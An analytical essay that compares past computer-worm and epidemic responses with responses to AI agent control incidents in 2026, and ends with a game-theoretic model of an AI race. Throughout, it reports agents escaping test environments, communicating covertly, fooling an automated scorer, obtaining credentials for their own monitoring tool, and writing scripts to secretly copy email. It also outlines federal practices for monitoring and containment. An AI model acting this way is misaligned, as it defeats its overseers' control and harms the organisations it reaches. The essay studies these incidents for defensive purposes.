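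The distinction between fixing one flaw and fixing a whole class of flaws applies well to AI agents. OpenAI's repairs in early July, like Berkeley's patch for fingerd, closed particular holes, and the agents soon found another way to communicate. A fix for the class would have to address whatever leads agents to look for a way around their limits when they get stuck. This is harder than it was for worms, because a buffer overflow has an exact definition that lets programmers check for it automatically, and nobody has yet defined the equivalent flaw in an AI agent well enough to do that.

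The danger of relying on many identical systems also applies to AI. Spafford estimated that the Morris worm reached at most 10% of the Internet because its machines ran different operating systems, and he noted that by 2003 they had become much more alike. Thousands of copies of one AI model are even more alike, so a weakness in one is likely to be in all of them.

Official guidance on AI incidents now borrows from cybersecurity practice, especially its methods for reporting and coordination. Cybersecurity had a central point for both within six weeks of its first major outbreak. Reporting and coordination helped people clean up after attacks, but Microsoft's customers got standard protection against buffer overflows only when Microsoft changed how it built Windows. The AI equivalent would be changing how developers train and test their models.

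## What small epidemics did for pandemic defence

A patch for the flaw that Slammer used worked against every copy of Slammer, but a vaccine or test developed after one epidemic may do much less against the next, because the next virus is usually different. Epidemics are therefore a better test of the fifth step, in which defences built after an early outbreak have to work against something new. They also show what happens to research funding once an outbreak ends.

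### SARS

In late 2002 a new coronavirus began spreading in southern China. It caused a lung disease called severe acute respiratory syndrome (SARS). Health workers stopped the outbreak within nine months, mainly by finding and isolating the sick. The World Health Organization (WHO) counted 8,096 cases and 774 deaths in its *Summary of probable SARS cases with onset of illness*.

Governments responded to SARS by rewriting the rules on reporting outbreaks. The old rules, from 1969, covered only cholera, plague and yellow fever. In 2005 WHO's members agreed on revised International Health Regulations, which took effect on 15 June 2007, according to UN News (2007). The change took four years, but a country now has to report any event that may be an international emergency within 24 hours of assessing it, whatever the disease.

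The new rules did less to make governments comply. At the end of 2019, WHO's office in China learned of a cluster of pneumonia cases in Wuhan from a notice on the city health commission's website. The 24-hour deadline for notifying WHO starts only once a government has assessed an event, and WHO can't penalise a government for assessing it slowly.

Research on a SARS vaccine went worse. Peter Hotez and Maria Elena Bottazzi, who run a vaccine centre in Texas, led a team that made one from the part of the virus that attaches to human cells. They grew it in yeast, a cheap and familiar method, and it protected mice. By 2016 they had made a batch good enough for early human trials. But nobody was catching SARS any more, and Texas Monthly's *Inside the Frantic and Frustrating Race to Develop a COVID-19 Vaccine* (2020) reports that MERS, Ebola and Zika had displaced it as a priority. The team put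 the vaccine in a freezer. Matthew Memoli, a US government virologist, told The New York Times (2021) that this was "a failure of our system of science".

Hotez (2020) told Congress in *Beyond Coronaviruses* that companies do not want to pay for a product "designed NOT to be used". He said a few million dollars for trials and a stockpile might have saved $10 billion to $100 billion when COVID-19 came.

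That is probably too optimistic, and Hotez was seeking money for the same vaccine when he said it. With no SARS patients, nobody could have tested whether the vaccine protected people, so the money would have bought safety data and a production method. The vaccine also might not have worked well against COVID-19. Hotez and Bottazzi (2020), in *Developing a low-cost and accessible COVID-19 vaccine for global health*, report that the attachment regions of the two viruses share more than 75% of their amino acids, but some antibodies that bind to one don't bind to the other. The frozen batch would have made at most 200,000 doses.

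The team reused the production method to make a second vaccine, matched to the new virus, which India authorised in December 2021 as Corbevax. That vaccine might have arrived sooner if the earlier work had continued.

### How South Korea changed after MERS

MERS (Middle East respiratory syndrome) is caused by another coronavirus, which people catch from camels and sometimes from each other. In May 2015 a 68-year-old man came home to South Korea from the Middle East with an illness that a doctor thought was minor. He went to several medical facilities over nine days before anyone diagnosed MERS. By then he had infected more than 30 people, according to WHO's *MERS shows vulnerability is universal* (2018). The outbreak reached 185 confirmed cases in South Korea, plus one in China, and killed 38 people.

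It spread mostly inside hospitals, and five patients infected 153 of the others. *Infectious disease-related laws* reports that the country's auditors found investigators had started late and stopped too early. The country also had too few laboratories. The national disease agency did every test itself until 30 May, and private hospitals joined only in June. The hospitals had no approved test kits, so officials first had to work out which research products were accurate enough to use on patients.

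The government then made several changes.

- Parliament added an article on disclosing information to the public during an outbreak.
- The disease agency gained wider powers and round-the-clock emergency centres staffed by epidemiologists.
- Regulators gained a procedure for authorising unlicensed tests in an emergency.
- The agency began meeting regularly with private laboratory experts.

Officials then had a chance to practise. During the Zika epidemic of 2016 they took about 60 days to authorise tests and get private laboratories running them. When another traveller brought MERS home in 2018, doctors diagnosed it in a day.

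South Korea found its first COVID-19 case on 20 January 2020. According to *Optimal Timing for Expanding Diagnostic Laboratories, South Korea* (Park, Kim and Lee, 2025), the disease agency invited manufacturers to submit tests on 28 January and published its own method for them to copy the next day. Regulators authorised the first kit on 4 February. By 7 February, 47 medical institutions had passed a proficiency test and begun testing patients, which raised national capacity from 2,000 to 20,000 tests a day. The process had taken 10 days instead of 60. When a large outbreak began at a church in Daegu later that month, officials could start testing about 9,000 of its members within two days. WHO did not list its first test for emergency use until 3 April.

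This is the strongest favourable case because it compares South Korea with itself, and the country's hospitals and habits changed far less between 2016 and 2020 than they differ from another country's. But Park and colleagues work for the agency they praise, and they give other reasons for the speed. The COVID-19 test used the same chemical technique as the Zika test, and South Korea had companies that could make the kits. Park and colleagues expect a completely unfamiliar pathogen would take longer. *COVID-19 in South Korea* adds that many experts thought the preparations insufficient, partly because the government had not built the specialised hospitals it needed.

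The reforms also fitted the last outbreak rather closely. Kim (2022), in *Biodefense and emergency use authorization*, points out that South Korea's emergency procedure covered medical devices such as test kits but not vaccines. The United States had the opposite problem. Congress created the American procedure after the 2001 anthrax letters, mainly to get medicines quickly to people who had been exposed. Both countries authorised a COVID-19 test on the same day, but the United States then tested far fewer people. It later authorised vaccines quickly, while South Korea was slow to do so.

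Kim attributes these differences to the events that shaped each procedure. A simpler explanation for the American delay is that many of the government's first test kits didn't work. But Kim's account may explain why private laboratories weren't ready to take over.

### What carried over to the COVID-19 vaccines

The most useful result of the MERS research was a way to hold the coronavirus spike protein in the shape it has before the virus enters a cell. The virus uses the spike to enter, and the spike changes shape in the process. A vaccine needs to present the earlier shape to the immune system, but loose spikes tend to flip into the later one.

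The idea for fixing this came from a 1966 trial of a vaccine against a common childhood lung infection, which made some children sicker. The virologist Barney Graham spent decades trying to understand why, as Scientific American's *For Billion-Dollar COVID Vaccines, Basic Government-Funded Science Laid the Groundwork* recounts. His work led to vaccines that lock viral proteins in their earlier shape.

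In 2017 Graham and other researchers did this for the MERS spike by replacing two of its building blocks with proline, a stiff amino acid that stops the protein from refolding. In mice this version produced more potent antibodies than the natural spike. The same change also worked on the spikes of other coronaviruses. When the new virus appeared, researchers made the change at the matching place in its spike, and *Proscan* notes that most approved COVID-19 vaccines now use it. Chinese scientists published the virus's genome on 11 January 2020, and the first volunteer received Moderna's vaccine 65 days later.

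The proline change carried over because coronavirus spikes refold in similar ways, even though other parts of them differ. Hotez's SARS vaccine relied on a part of the spike that differs more between the viruses. Research into how a whole family of viruses works was therefore more useful in 2020 than a finished vaccine against one virus.

The speed came from decades of research on messenger RNA, the technology in Moderna's vaccine, as well as from the MERS work. The proline change was not essential, since the Oxford–AstraZeneca vaccine did not use it. *A stabilized MERS-CoV spike ferritin nanoparticle vaccine* reports that MERS itself still had no approved vaccine by early 2026, after 2,627 confirmed cases and 947 deaths.

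### Ebola and the fund that followed

The Ebola outbreak in West Africa between 2014 and 2016 was small compared with COVID-19, but it infected about 28,600 people and killed more than 11,300. Canadian government scientists had shown by 2005 that an experimental vaccine protected monkeys, but when the outbreak began, nobody had funded the trials needed to find out whether it protected people.

A trial in Guinea finally tested whether an Ebola vaccine protected people, starting in March 2015. Whenever doctors confirmed a new case, researchers listed the patient's contacts and the contacts of those contacts. They chose at random whether to vaccinate that group at once or after three weeks. From ten days after the random choice, nobody in the groups assigned to immediate vaccination fell ill with Ebola, compared with 16 people in the delayed groups. The estimated protection was 100%, but with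 so few cases the true figure could have been as low as 69%.

About nine-tenths of the deaths had already happened when the trial began. But the researchers could run it only because people were still catching Ebola, so the outbreak gave them knowledge they could not have gained beforehand. In the next large outbreak, in the Democratic Republic of the Congo from 2018 to 2020, health workers gave the vaccine to about 300,000 people. More than 2,200 people still died, partly because armed conflict and distrust kept health workers away.

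The delay also led several governments and charities to launch the Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations (CEPI) in January 2017, with $460 million to pay for vaccines against epidemic diseases that companies had little reason to work on. The same problem had stopped Hotez's team a year earlier. CEPI made MERS one of its first targets and funded a MERS vaccine at Oxford, where researchers later used the same harmless carrier virus in their COVID-19 vaccine. By 23 January 2020, CEPI was also funding work on COVID-19 vaccines, including Moderna's.

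### The cost of a false alarm

In February 1976 laboratories identified a new influenza virus in army recruits at Fort Dix, New Jersey. It had spread to more than 200 recruits and resembled the 1918 pandemic virus, and people under 50 had no antibodies to it. An expert committee recommended vaccinating the whole population.

The decision was urgent because manufacturers grew the vaccine in fertilised hens' eggs and had just finished making that year's supply, after which they usually slaughtered their roosters. If they did so, they could not make more vaccine for several months. One committee member suggested making the vaccine and storing it. The government chose to give it to people, at a budgeted cost of $137 million.

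*Reflections on the 1976 Swine Flu Vaccination Program* (Sencer and Millar, 2006) describes how the campaign went wrong. Manufacturers refused to release the vaccine until the government accepted liability for side effects, which suggested to the public that the vaccine was dangerous. The campaign vaccinated 45 million people in ten weeks, and doctors then began to find cases among them of Guillain-Barré syndrome, a nerve disorder that can cause paralysis. The government stopped the campaign on 16 December, and the virus never spread beyond Fort Dix.

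Later studies put the excess at about ten cases of the syndrome per million vaccinations, or about 450 in all. Between 3% and 10% of patients with the syndrome die, which suggests 14 to 45 deaths. Counting deaths alone, a campaign like this is worthwhile if

$$p \times D > C$$

where $p$ is the chance of a pandemic, $D$ is the number of deaths the vaccine would then prevent, and $C$ is the number it causes. The influenza pandemic of 1968 killed about 100,000 Americans. If vaccination could have prevented a tenth of that number, $D$ is 10,000, and even with $C$ at 45 the campaign was worthwhile if the chance of a pandemic was above 0.45%. The experts had good reason to think it was higher.

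The calculation changes if a false alarm makes people refuse a later vaccine they need. If those refusals caused another 1,000 deaths, the chance of a pandemic would have had to be above 10%. Nobody knows the real number of deaths. *Responding to Vaccine Safety Signals during Pandemic Influenza* mentions lost confidence in officials and sustained effects on people's willingness to seek vaccines, but doesn't measure either.

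The 2009 influenza pandemic was real but much milder than expected, and it too damaged trust. In France only 8% of the population took the vaccine. *Vaccine hesitancy among general practitioners in Southern France* mentions anger at the campaign's cost and at officials' alarmist messages, but also a decision to bypass family doctors and older controversies over other vaccines, so the false alarm was only part of the cause.

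Sencer and Millar argue that officials should prefer overreaction when lives are at stake. Sencer directed the Center for Disease Control (CDC), the federal disease agency, and lost his job over the campaign, so he is not a neutral judge. I think he was right to order the vaccine. But storing it until the virus appeared somewhere else would have kept most of the benefit without exposing 45 million people to the risk of a side effect. The danger of waiting was that influenza might spread faster than officials could hand out the stored doses.

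### Panic and neglect

Public health specialists often describe a cycle of panic and neglect, in which governments spend heavily during an outbreak and lose interest afterwards. Funding figures mostly fit this pattern.

| Funding | Earlier level | Later level | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ebola research worldwide | $594 million in 2015 | About $360 million in 2018 | −39% |
| US hospital preparedness | $515 million in 2003 | $275.5 million in 2020 | −47% |
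| US state and local preparedness | Peak in 2006 | About 2017 | −40% |

The Ebola figures come from *Keep focus on emerging infections, Disease X*, and the others from *Reexamining Health-Care Coalitions in Light of COVID-19* and *Strengthening US Public Health Preparedness and Response Operations*. None of the American figures appear to be adjusted for inflation, so the cuts were probably larger in real terms.

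Funding for Ebola research declined, but in 2018 it was still twice the $178 million of 2014. Some decline was reasonable after the vaccine trial had succeeded. The larger problem was that money followed the most recent outbreak. Coronavirus research received $41 million in 2018, about a ninth as much as Ebola research, although two dangerous coronaviruses had appeared in the previous 16 years. WHO had named both as research priorities in 2017 and 2018, but *Scientometric trends for coronaviruses and other emerging viral infections* found that research on them did not grow relative to research on other diseases.

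Routine work seems to have suffered more than research. *Public health prevention and emergency preparedness funding in the United States* (Sen-Crowe, McKenney and Elkbuli, 2020) found that CDC funding for prevention and preparedness fell between 2011 and 2020, while prevention funding at the National Institutes of Health, the main research funder, rose between 2008 and 2019. Local health departments lost more than 51,000 jobs in the decade after 2008, although the recession must have caused some of those losses.

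The cycle continued after COVID-19. *The Wild Side of Science*, published in 2025, reports large cuts to disease surveillance only a few years after the pandemic.

### COVID-19 as the test

COVID-19 showed how far the earlier outbreaks had led to adequate defences. Vaccines arrived in about 11 months, faster than for any earlier new disease, but by then countries had reported well over a million deaths. Most of the world did not meet the sixth step's requirement that defences be in use in time, though a few countries met it for a while.

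Several of the countries that did well against COVID-19 had recent experience of smaller epidemics. South Korea, with a population of 52 million, reported about 900 COVID-19 deaths by the end of 2020. Taiwan, which had 346 SARS cases in 2003, reported seven deaths, and Vietnam, which had 63 SARS cases, reported 35.

Other countries don't fit the pattern. Canada had 251 SARS cases but reported more than 15,000 COVID-19 deaths in 2020, a death rate over 20 times South Korea's. New Zealand had a single SARS case and reported 25 COVID-19 deaths that year. Like Taiwan, it is an island country that closed its borders early, and South Korea's only land border was already shut. *The Evolution of Vigilance and Its Atrophy Preceding the COVID-19 Global Pandemic* notes that South Korea also had more hospital beds per person than almost any other rich country. But it also cites a poll in which South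 Koreans followed health advice more closely in 2020 than in 2015, as one would expect if MERS had changed their behaviour.

So experience of small epidemics was neither necessary nor sufficient for a good result. It probably helped where a government turned it into procedures and kept practising them. South Korea's 10-day expansion of testing is good evidence for this, but its low death rate is weaker evidence because many other things affect deaths.

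### How far epidemics resemble AI outbreaks

Disease surveillance corresponds loosely to monitoring AI agents, genetic sequencing and tests correspond to detectors, and adaptable vaccine technologies correspond to countermeasures that work on more than one model.

The match between tests and detectors is the weakest of these. A COVID-19 test detects known stretches of the virus's genetic code, so researchers could design one within days of seeing the genome. AI developers can copy every number in a model, but they don't know which patterns in those numbers will make it misbehave. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* complains that developers usually retrain a misbehaving model until the behaviour becomes rare, without finding its cause.

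Like a computer worm, a virus can't work out what the defenders are doing. Random mutations can make a test stop working, but scientists can aim the test at parts of the genome that rarely change. The agents of July 2026, by contrast, set out to fool an automated scorer.

The problem of strains probably applies to AI too. A detector trained on one model's misbehaviour may miss another's, much as some SARS antibodies failed against SARS-CoV-2. The proline change suggests looking for features that different models share. But coronaviruses share an ancestor and a way of entering cells, and nobody has shown that misaligned models have anything so specific in common.

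AI developers have two advantages over epidemiologists. They can copy a misaligned model and test a countermeasure on it thousands of times without infecting anyone, whereas the researchers in Guinea needed an epidemic to test theirs. Developers can also choose when to release their next model. South Korea happened to have four and a half years between MERS and COVID-19, but an AI company that needs more time to finish a defence can delay its next model, provided that it is willing to accept the consequences and its competitors do not release one first.

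## Where money, people and rules went after the 2026 incidents

Between July and early December 2026, AI developers reassigned staff, the British government promised new money, and American agencies published advice on handling AI agents that escape control. The fourth of the six steps requires resources like these to reach defensive research. Some did, but others were already on their way before July or went to things that have little to do with misaligned AI.

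### What developers, governments and funders did

Britain announced its funding on 24 October, four days before its annual budget. The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* reports an extra £120 million (roughly $160 million) for AISI. The same package included £100 million for a laboratory that will use AI to detect and track biological threats. The laboratory may be worth funding, but it won't help detect AI agents that falsify their records.

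A larger budget does not guarantee more testing. *Why India must have a plan to play with AI fire*, an opinion article in The New Indian Express, says that AISI's time with a model before release has reportedly shrunk from five weeks to five days. If so, AISI would need at least seven times as many testers to do the same work. The July agents took about three days to get from their main message board to Hugging Face's servers, so a five-day test would leave little time to study similar behaviour.

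Developers could act faster than governments because they already employed people who could do the work. Anthropic moved about 150 engineers to defensive work, which would be worth $75 million a year at a guessed cost of $500,000 per engineer. Nvidia, the chip maker, pledged computing worth $50 million a year. OpenAI widened its monitoring of agents and called for safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. With a safety case, the developer has to show that a system is safe, so outsiders don't have to show that it is dangerous.

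About two months after the break-in became public, OpenAI also announced a new system for disclosing incidents and described six more cases, according to The Indian Express' *How ‘rogue’ AI agents became a ‘warning shot’ about humans losing control*. It disclosed another on 18 November. Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’* reports that after its context was reset, an agent wrote scripts to secretly copy outgoing email to an unauthorised recipient, but never ran them. OpenAI suspected that the behaviour came from training models to resist prompt injections, which are hostile instructions hidden in material that an agent reads.

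The November disclosure was better than most of the summer's disclosures. It came a few weeks after the event, whereas the public waited 97 days to hear about the Medicare portal. It also described a near miss and offered a possible cause that researchers could test. OpenAI still decided what to publish, and nobody outside the company can tell what it left out.

Outside the companies, much of the work depends on a few donors. Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, reports that Redwood Research, one of the organisations that investigated the Hugging Face break-in, runs on a $36 million grant from the foundation Coefficient Giving. The foundation's chief executive, Alexander Berger, expects AI wealth to add roughly $40 billion a year to American philanthropy of every kind, provided OpenAI and Anthropic list their shares. Stan points out that the money for scrutinising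 AI companies therefore depends on those companies' valuations. A bad enough outbreak could lower the valuations and leave investigators with less money when they had more to investigate.

Skilled people may be scarcer than money. *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* (Johnson, 2026) describes complaints that OpenAI and Anthropic rely too heavily on a few little-known organisations, such as METR and Redwood, and should use established incident-response firms. Those firms know how to trace an intruder through a network but have much less experience of tracing an agent's behaviour to the training that produced it, so a full inquiry would need both kinds of investigator.

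### The ten practices of October

On 16 October the US National Security Agency (NSA), Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published ten voluntary practices for organisations that train or test highly capable agents. Their document uses "super intelligence" instead of "AI" because an executive order required federal agencies to do so, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*.

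NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026) defines a control incident as one or more agents taking significant uninstructed actions that compromise limits an operator has set to define the task or ensure human oversight. The limits can be explicit or implicit, and the actions need not affect anyone outside the company. An action is uninstructed if neither the operator nor an attacker directed it. If an agent obeys a prompt injection, the agencies do not treat its actions as the primary cause of a control incident.

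The agencies define a near miss as an occurrence that posed a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of becoming a control incident but did not become one. Unlike the definition given earlier, theirs does not require a risk of serious harm.

These definitions would have settled a September argument about the posts on the German wiki, which OpenAI had not classed as a security incident. The agencies list unauthorised communication with external parties as an example of a control incident, even if the agent breaks into nothing. They also list unauthorised financial transactions and the manipulation of physical machinery. The email scripts that OpenAI disclosed in November would probably count as a near miss.

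The practices fall into five stages.

| Stage | What the practices cover | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Prepare | Technical controls and staff readiness | Single-use machines, a strict list of permitted network connections, drills, outside auditors |
| Detect | Watching for unexpected activity and protecting the monitors | Monitoring of agents' reasoning, traps for agents that leave their permitted area |
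| Respond | Keeping evidence and stopping the activity | Saved copies of the model, tamper-resistant logs, automatic shutdown |
| Recover | Checking containment before a restart | Replaying the incident to see whether the new controls would catch it |
| Report | Telling affected parties, the government and the public | Timelines and transcripts for the victims' responders |

The advice on monitors assumes that agents will attack them. According to the National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*, operators should watch the model, the software that runs it, the host machine and the network. They should also keep agents from reaching the monitors or the logs, try to defeat their own monitors, and treat anything the model writes as a possible attack on the monitor that reads it. The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* reports that operators should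 also have shutdown policies for when a monitor fails or is tampered with.

These precautions respond to real weaknesses. METR's president, Chris Painter, told Congress in October that leading companies rely almost entirely on AI systems to monitor their models during testing, because there is too much data for people to read. According to The New Indian Express, OpenAI's agents at one point obtained credentials for the security tool meant to monitor them.

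The advice on evidence is probably the most useful part for researchers. The agencies want developers to keep the model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour), intermediate versions saved during training, and records of actions that the controls rejected. Researchers could test the intermediate versions to find when in training the misbehaviour first appeared. The agencies also ask developers to have people verify key facts and to cross-check them with models from a different family, which are less likely to share the misbehaving model's blind spots.

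When an incident happens during training, the agencies ask for a recovery that doesn't reinforce the behaviour or make it harder to detect. Carlsmith warned that penalties for lying could make it harder to detect by teaching a model to avoid only the lies that people catch.

The agencies ask developers to notify everyone whose systems an agent compromised, including systems it used only to reach its final target. They also ask developers to meet their legal duties first, then voluntarily send NIST and the NSA information about control incidents and near misses. The agencies say these reports should explain the agent's unsanctioned actions as well as the damage, and that public disclosure should come as early as feasible.

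The agencies left severity scores to future work, so companies have no common threshold for a "significant" action. The National Law Review also notes that the document does not address legal privilege, which lets companies keep some communications with their lawyers confidential. The Review recommends that companies have lawyers direct investigations where appropriate. A company could follow all the advice on evidence and still not share its report with outside researchers.

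The United States is setting firmer deadlines for reporting ordinary cyberattacks. Rules that CISA is still completing will require operators of critical infrastructure to report a significant cyber incident within 72 hours, according to Mondaq's *Looming Incident Reporting Mandates*. Congress passed the underlying law in 2022, and CISA proposed the details in 2024. Cotra expected that within six months agents would be capable of hiding inside an AI company. A compulsory reporting rule for AI incidents would arrive years after that if it took as long as CISA's.

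### What was already under way

Federal work on AI incidents began well before the break-in. In July 2025 the White House's AI Action Plan called for the government to add AI to its existing incident-response practices. On 14 May 2026 NIST held a workshop on AI incidents with more than 400 participants (NIST, *Workshop on SI Incident Management*, 2026). Raunak and Cihon presented the Action Plan's recommendations there (*AI Incident Management*, 2026). Other slides from that day, NIST's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), distinguished the continuous exchange of safety information among developers and others from formal reports to a government body.

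NIST would probably have published some guidance without the July incidents, but they seem to have brought it forward and narrowed its scope. The May workshop covered attacks on AI systems, misuse and malfunction as well as unintended actions, while the October practices deal only with agents that exceed their limits, mainly during training and testing. The practices built on the workshop, but NIST issued them more than two weeks before its workshop report.

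MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* describes NIST's plans to update its main incident-response guide, which it has not yet done, and to study how monitoring, logging and information-sharing need to change.

The Straits Times connects Britain's £120 million package to the summer's incidents and to wider fears about AI hacking. Two days before the package, on 22 October, governments and companies shut down websites after AI models found critical flaws in PHP, a widely used programming language. Ministers could hardly have planned the package in two days, but the wider fears might have led them to spend more on AI security even if every agent had stayed inside its test.

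Private funders had also announced new money before OpenAI's disclosure on 21 July, including a $160 million grant to Resolution and a $10 million fund for multi-agent safety. Together with Redwood's grant, these total $206 million. The extra money for AISI and the first year of Nvidia's pledge total about $210 million. The two totals cover different periods, so it means little that they are nearly equal. But crediting all the year's new safety money to the break-in would overstate its effect by about a factor of two, even before allowing for the other causes of Britain's decision.

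The clearest effect of the incidents was that two companies spent staff time on problems they had previously missed or kept quiet about. Anthropic searched its old test runs because of OpenAI's disclosure, and OpenAI set disclosure rules after outsiders found its agents' wiki posts. There are no published figures for what this work cost.

### Containment, detection, forecasting and root causes

How people interpret the incidents affects which defences they want to fund. Those who attribute the incidents to badly secured test environments will fund containment, while those who think agents will learn to hide their reasoning will want to know why agents misbehave at all. Kapoor and Narayanan (2026), in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, write that the AI safety community has largely treated the incidents as a crisis for alignment, and they look for a middle ground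 between that community and cybersecurity specialists.

| Measure | Size | Main purpose | Connection with the incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten federal practices | Voluntary advice | Containment and detection | Already planned, probably brought forward |
| OpenAI's wider monitoring | Cost unknown | Detection | Followed them |
| OpenAI's call for safety cases | No sum attached | Forecasting | Followed them |
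| OpenAI's disclosure system | Cost unknown | Root causes, if the reports are detailed enough | Response to them |
| Extra money for AISI | £120 million | Mostly forecasting, through tests before release | Partly a response |
| Anthropic's reassigned engineers | About 150 people | Mixed | Followed them |
| Nvidia's computing | $50 million a year | Depends on who uses it | Followed them |
| British biosecurity laboratory | £100 million | None of the four | Weak |

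Root causes received the least attention. The advice on preserving evidence would help researchers look for them, and OpenAI guessed at what caused the email scripts, but none of the published sums is clearly reserved for finding out why agents look for ways around their limits.

*Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them* (Verma, 2026) argues that AI companies moved quickly to contain their agents after the summer, but that their ability to detect a loss of control did not keep pace with their models. There is good evidence for the claim about detection. According to Johnson, many of the companies' own researchers think hundreds or even thousands of similar escapes may have happened over the summer. ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps* reports that traditional monitoring may miss changes in a model's behaviour and unauthorised actions by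 agents. It adds that investigators may struggle to reproduce an incident because an AI system can respond differently in similar conditions.

Companies had sensible reasons to start with containment. An engineer can check a firewall in an afternoon by trying to get past it, but measuring what a monitor misses is much harder. Containment also gives people time to build better monitors, if they use the time for that.

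But containment mainly protects tests. A developer can cut a hacking exercise off from the internet, but customers want agents that can search the web, send email and use other companies' software. The agent that got around the Medicare portal's blocks needed internet access to do its job. For agents like that one, developers have to rely mainly on monitoring. The criticism that the response favoured containment over detection is therefore right, although OpenAI's wider monitoring and the federal advice show that detection was not ignored.

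All these sums are tiny compared with spending on AI capability. Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta together put more than $400 billion into capital projects in 2025, much of it for AI data centres. The roughly $210 million from Britain and Nvidia is about 0.05% of that. This comparison exaggerates the imbalance, because data centres also serve ordinary customers and AI companies do safety research that they don't itemise in public. Defensive research may also need less money, since a useful detector may cost far less than the model it monitors. But even if the true share were 20 times larger, it would be only about 1%.

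### Why a racer may ignore a shared disaster

Developers may spend money on safety after a warning and still refuse to slow down. Tan (2026) offers a mathematical reason for this in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, which first appeared in December 2025 under a different title.

Two rivals race to deploy AGI. The first to deploy pays a cost $I$. With probability $\pi$ the system is aligned and the winner gains a prize worth $V$. Otherwise there is a disaster that costs each side $D$, including the side that waited. If the loser gets no share of the prize, the payoffs for leading and following are

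$$L = \pi V - (1-\pi)D - I$$

$$F = -(1-\pi)D$$

A developer prefers leading to following when $L$ is greater than $F$. The disaster appears in both lines, so it cancels out, and the condition becomes

$$V > \frac{I}{\pi}$$

Suppose $I$ is 10 and $\pi$ is 0.8. The developer deploys once the prize is worth more than 12.5, however bad the disaster would be. If it had no rival, it would want a positive expected payoff, and the prize would have to exceed

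$$\frac{I + (1-\pi)D}{\pi}$$

That is 37.5 when $D$ is 100 and 262.5 when $D$ is 1,000. Between 12.5 and this upper figure, the developer expects to lose by deploying but deploys anyway, because it expects to lose more if its rival goes first. This range, called the suicide region, widens as the disaster gets worse.

Tan concludes that a warning shot will not slow the race by itself. It may convince both sides that $D$ is larger, but $D$ does not affect their choice. Nuclear deterrence works differently, because a country that refrains from a first strike can expect to avoid the war. In Tan's race, a developer that refrains suffers the disaster anyway if its rival's system is misaligned.

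### Which assumptions matter

The cancellation depends mainly on what happens when a developer waits. Tan assumes that its rival deploys instead, with the same chance of disaster. Suppose the rival does so only with probability $r$, and otherwise both hold off and neither gains nor loses. The prize then has to exceed

$$\frac{I + (1-r)(1-\pi)D}{\pi}$$

When $r$ is 1, this is Tan's result. When $r$ is 0.5, the threshold is 25 for a disaster of 100 and 137.5 for a disaster of 1,000, so the size of the disaster matters again. So a warning could slow both sides if it makes each think the other might also wait. Tan mentions a model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon at the RAND Corporation in which mutual restraint is stable if the harm from misalignment exceeds the advantage of moving first. That model describes a choice made before the race begins, but Tan thinks the race is already under way.

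What people learn from a warning also matters. A break-in by an AI agent is stronger evidence of how likely developers are to lose control, which is $1-\pi$, than of how bad a catastrophe would be. Unlike $D$, $\pi$ does not cancel. If the July incidents cut a developer's estimate of $\pi$ from 0.8 to 0.4, its threshold would double from 12.5 to 25, but this would make no difference if the developer thinks the prize is worth thousands.

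Warnings can even speed up the race. If a developer believes its own system is more likely to be safe than its rival's, it has an extra reason to go first, which Tan calls the saviour premium:

$$D(\pi_{\text{self}} - \pi_{\text{rival}})$$

With $\pi_{\text{self}}$ at 0.8, $\pi_{\text{rival}}$ at 0.75 and $D$ at 100, the premium is 5 and the threshold falls from 12.5 to 6.25. If a warning doubles the estimate of $D$, the threshold falls to zero. But it matters whose agents misbehave, because the premium can turn negative for a company that has just had an outbreak and now doubts that it is safer than its rival.

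In Tan's model, safety comes only from time. The chance of an aligned system is

$$\pi = 1 - e^{-\lambda\tau}$$

where $\tau$ is the time spent on safety research and $\lambda$ is how fast that research progresses. Neither side can choose $\lambda$, so the basic model leaves out the kind of response that the fourth step requires. If a warning brings in enough money and people to double $\lambda$, a developer can reach the same level of safety in half the time.

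Developers have some reason to pay for this even under Tan's payoffs. A developer that intends to deploy anyway gains $V + D$ for each unit increase in $\pi$ it achieves. A warning that increases $D$ therefore gives it more reason to invest in safety, but no more reason to wait. Tan leaves safety investment to later work and expects unequal investment to be one source of the saviour premium.

### Changing the payoffs

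Tan proposes private liability as a way to make a warning effective. If only the company that deploys has to pay when its system proves misaligned, the liability appears in $L$ but not in $F$, so it doesn't cancel. In Tan's equation, the liability must equal $2D$ for the company to wait as long as society would want, because the disaster harms two sides. In the example with a disaster of 100, the liability is 200 and the threshold rises to 62.5.

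Tan acknowledges that nobody could pay twice the cost of a global catastrophe, and no court would be left to collect it. Tan therefore proposes that developers deposit money in advance and lose it if they deploy without independent safety certification, whether or not anything goes wrong. This is a stronger deterrent than the equation implies. A certain loss of 40 has the same expected cost as a 20% chance of losing 200, so a deposit of 40 would deter equally well in the example. The scheme still depends on certifiers being able to tell a safe system from an unsafe one.

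Sharing the prize would also help. If the loser receives a share $S$ of the prize, the threshold for leading becomes

$$\frac{I}{(1-2S)\pi}$$

In the example, a 40% share raises it to 62.5, and with an equal split neither side gains by going first. One way to arrange this is a windfall clause, which commits the winner to share its profits. Rivals that call each other untrustworthy may struggle to agree on one.

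Reliable monitoring of rivals would let a developer slow down while it could see that they were far behind. But Tan expects monitoring to cause a dash near the end, when the losing side can see that it is about to lose, and so recommends combining monitoring with prize-sharing.

### What developers did

By early December, no measure described here had imposed new liability on developers or shared the prize. The federal practices were voluntary, and senators had only discussed stricter liability. The conditions Tan thinks would make a warning effective had therefore not been met, and the test is whether developers slowed down anyway.

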